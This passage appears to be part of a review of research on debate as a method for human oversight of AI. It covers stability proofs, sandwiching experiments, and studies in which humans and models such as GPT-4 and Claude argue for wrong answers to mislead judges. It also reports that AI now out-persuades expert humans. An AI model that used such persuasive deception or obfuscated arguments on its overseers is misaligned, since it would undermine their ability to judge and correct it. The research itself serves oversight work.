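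Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive average score, whatever Bob does, if she knows whether each smaller claim is true and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is ideally small. A claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two-thirds of them do. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could overturn the conclusion every time.

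They also proved that if Alice always gives wrong answers, Bob can keep her average score close to zero, even if her argument is unstable. He needs only somewhat more computing power than she has, if she splits each claim into a few parts. But the proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs to know the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrected by changing the definition of stability.

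Barnes commented on the protocol below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the new protocol rejects both if they are unstable. She did not think it solved the examples from 2020. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested that many people should change their views after learning that the problem affects only which true answers debate can establish. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. She conceded that the honest debaters at OpenAI might have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

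Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged that they had not settled how many real questions have stable arguments. Independent evidence can make an argument stable, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is really independent. When a commenter asked what happens if one debater knows where the flaw is and the other does not, Irving answered that the theory assumes debaters with similar knowledge and abilities. A much stronger debater could make arguments that the other cannot answer.

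*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that removes some of the limitations. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on small errors. Otherwise he picks one of its parts at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim when fewer than half do, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a paper she has lied about. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, whatever the other side does.

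The new protocol covers the same class of stable problems as the earlier one, so it does not help with long arguments in which every step matters. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask people for answers and use them. Further progress would require an assumption about how people arrive at those answers.

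## Sandwiching and later tests with non-expert judges

By 2021, language models contained enough knowledge of some subjects to fill the expert's role. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a design called *sandwiching*. It requires a model that is better at some task than one group of people but worse than a second group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. The experts only check the result at the end.

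For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The non-experts could ask the same question in several ways and accept only consistent answers. Doctors would then judge the advice.

Unlike Christiano's self-interested experts, a model in a sandwiching experiment may give a bad answer simply because it is imitating a badly informed writer. The design therefore tests whether people can get knowledge from an unreliable source, but not necessarily whether they can resist one that is trying to mislead them. Cotra wrote that conversations with Christiano and others had informed her thinking and that other researchers had had similar ideas, but this does not show that sandwiching came from his proposal.

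### The first sandwiching experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, which used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic that was far weaker than current models. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions, many of which need specialized knowledge. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they relied on the chatbot to find the relevant parts. They could question it however they liked but could not retrain it.

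| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the chatbot, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot did about ten percentage points better than the chatbot alone, but they were overconfident. On MMLU, when the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

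One of their more successful methods resembled the cross-examination in the OpenAI debates. They asked the chatbot whether one answer was true, cleared the conversation, then asked about the next answer. This made it easier to notice when the chatbot contradicted itself.

Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design in ways that limit the result. They used published answers instead of experts and showed participants the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which methods worked. People supervising a very advanced AI would not have that feedback. They also left out the best participant in each of the two groups of five. These two scored 84% and 89% without the chatbot, better than the chatbot itself, so they did not belong in the less capable group. But leaving them out also removed people whom the chatbot might not have helped.

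Sandwiching becomes harder to arrange as models improve, because it needs experts who are still better than the model.

### Debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University went back to using people as the experts. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for one of two answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short quotations. Writers earned $0.10 when an argument for the correct answer convinced a judge, and $0.50 when an argument for the wrong answer did. The team recruited 194 judges online and gave them 90 seconds to look at the story and the accompanying material.

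Showing judges the quotations helped, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had considered it the most tempting mistake. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% when they also saw the arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

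When each side gives only one argument, neither has to answer the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a written rebuttal to each argument (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They also chose the 16 best judges from a group of 32, gave them five minutes for each judgment, and let them decline to answer. The judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations. When the researchers gave them a stronger reason to decline if unsure, these figures fell to 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

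*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with questions from the same collection. It described the study as a variant of sandwiching in which human debaters stood in for powerful future AI systems. The 19 participants, 12 of them members of the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could see only the passages of the story that debaters quoted. They could ask questions, and they decided when to end the debate.

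The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Consultancy models a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a system learns to defend whatever it has said. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

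Judges also stated how confident they were, and received a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability they gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who gives the correct answer only a 10% chance scores −3.3 before the penalty for length. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to declare the question a coin toss than to talk to a consultant.

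In about half of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant, which an opponent could have supplied. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. More practice might reduce both problems, but it would also make dishonest debaters better.

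The difference between debate and consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the team started the debates in February 2023 and did not develop consultancy until June.

### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why debate helped in their study and not in the earlier ones. Their debaters always had to expect another round, so a lie that sounded good at first could still make them lose the debate. Judges could ask about whatever confused them. The judges also had to rely on the debaters, whereas those in the earlier studies could search the story themselves and pay little attention to the arguments.

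The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and some well-chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which is easier to beat because its judges depend on a single source that is wrong half the time. A judge with no story and no debaters could only guess, so some of the improvement from 50% to 84% may have come from the quotations, which Michael and colleagues did not test without arguments. Debate's advantage over consultancy is harder to attribute to the quotations, since consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters together. Having an opposing debater choose half of the quotations may have mattered more.

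Michael and colleagues also did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, although the OpenAI team had. But the OpenAI team was trying to defeat its own method, and its physics questions depended on long chains of reasoning. A few quotations can often settle a question about a story, and the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

### A hidden text and a missing skill

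Hiding a story from the judge makes the debaters better informed than the judge, but not more skilled. The judge could answer the question after reading the story for half an hour. If one debater says a character was on the Moon and the other quotes a line that places him on Earth, any careful reader can see the conflict.

A lack of skill is harder to make up for. A radiologist could show a layperson every part of a scan, and the layperson still wouldn't know whether a shadow was a tumor. In Christiano's example of physicists and an undergraduate, the undergraduate may likewise not understand the evidence even after seeing all of it.

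Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only a limited kind of expertise. They did not know whether the result would extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion, and they said debaters might be unable to put expert intuition into a short argument. Hiding the text is practical because the test is easy to repeat with new stories and the answers are mostly clear. But it leaves out much of what would make a more intelligent AI difficult to supervise.

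### Models take over as debaters

Michael and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 play the expert. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference too small to be meaningful. One reason for the similar results was that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of those where it argued for the correct one. In 2023, people were therefore still better than GPT-4 at playing a deceptive AI.

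Models soon became more useful debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again used stories that the judge could not read. To make a debater more persuasive, they generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most convincing. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and answers. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%, respectively. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This suggests that greater skill helps the honest side more, as supporters of debate hope, at least when both sides have that skill and the judge can trust the quotations.

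In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. The judges were a range of other models and 507 people without expertise in these fields, who were divided among several versions of the experiment. Each person chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and then chose again. About half of the people started with a mistaken view of the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy on these aircraft in the 1970s only concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

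| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people who read a debate was statistically significant, but they started almost nine percentage points below the 50% that guessing would give. Their final accuracy was far below the 88% in the study by Khan and colleagues. The lack of a text to quote may explain some of this gap, although the debates were also short and many judges started with a false belief. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident people, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

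Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, the small Gemma-3-4B became significantly worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined by an amount that could have been chance. Carro and colleagues suggested that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the models probably knew many of the facts from training. They also acknowledged that some of the models were not much weaker than the debaters, and that no experts in these fields had checked the statements. The difference between people and models still matters for the original idea, because if a model replaces a human judge to save time, its verdicts may not show how a person would have judged the same debate.

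Weak-to-strong generalization, a line of research that OpenAI introduced in 2023, also replaces the human supervisor with a weaker model. Researchers train a stronger model on the weaker model's labels and measure how far it surpasses the weaker model.

### How reliable judges need to be

Most of these studies tested whether debate did significantly better than some alternative. In 2025, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes argued for a higher standard. She wanted experiments to test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question reach the correct answer very reliably. She pointed out that a study looking for a significant gain over a baseline needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

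Irving agreed, and had recently told Jacob Pfau that this high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. He also thought that the later experiments had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and that researchers needed new sets of questions designed to bring them out.

The higher standard makes sense for training because a judge who is right 84% of the time rewards a lie in about one debate out of six, and training would reinforce whatever made those lies succeed. The two most accurate judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right in all 36 of their debates, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. Careful judges may therefore be able to reach the OpenAI team's target of 90%, at least on questions about stories, but researchers would have to test them on new debates to rule out luck.

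High accuracy means little without a baseline. One of the participants whom Bowman and colleagues left out scored 89% on the timed stories without help. If that person had reached 90% after a debate, the gain would have been only one percentage point. A convincing study would need judges who do poorly alone but almost never fail with the method.

### Whether people are still persuasive enough

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In 2023, by contrast, student debaters were much better than GPT-4 at defending a wrong answer. Good results with human debaters are therefore weaker evidence than they were.

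The finding is most worrying for consultancy, where nobody answers the persuader. In a debate, the honest side can be as persuasive as the liar, and the results from Khan and colleagues suggest that this can help the judge. But their debaters were much weaker than current models and could quote from a text. Researchers can now use models as the most persuasive debaters, but they still need human judges to find out whether people can tell which side is honest.
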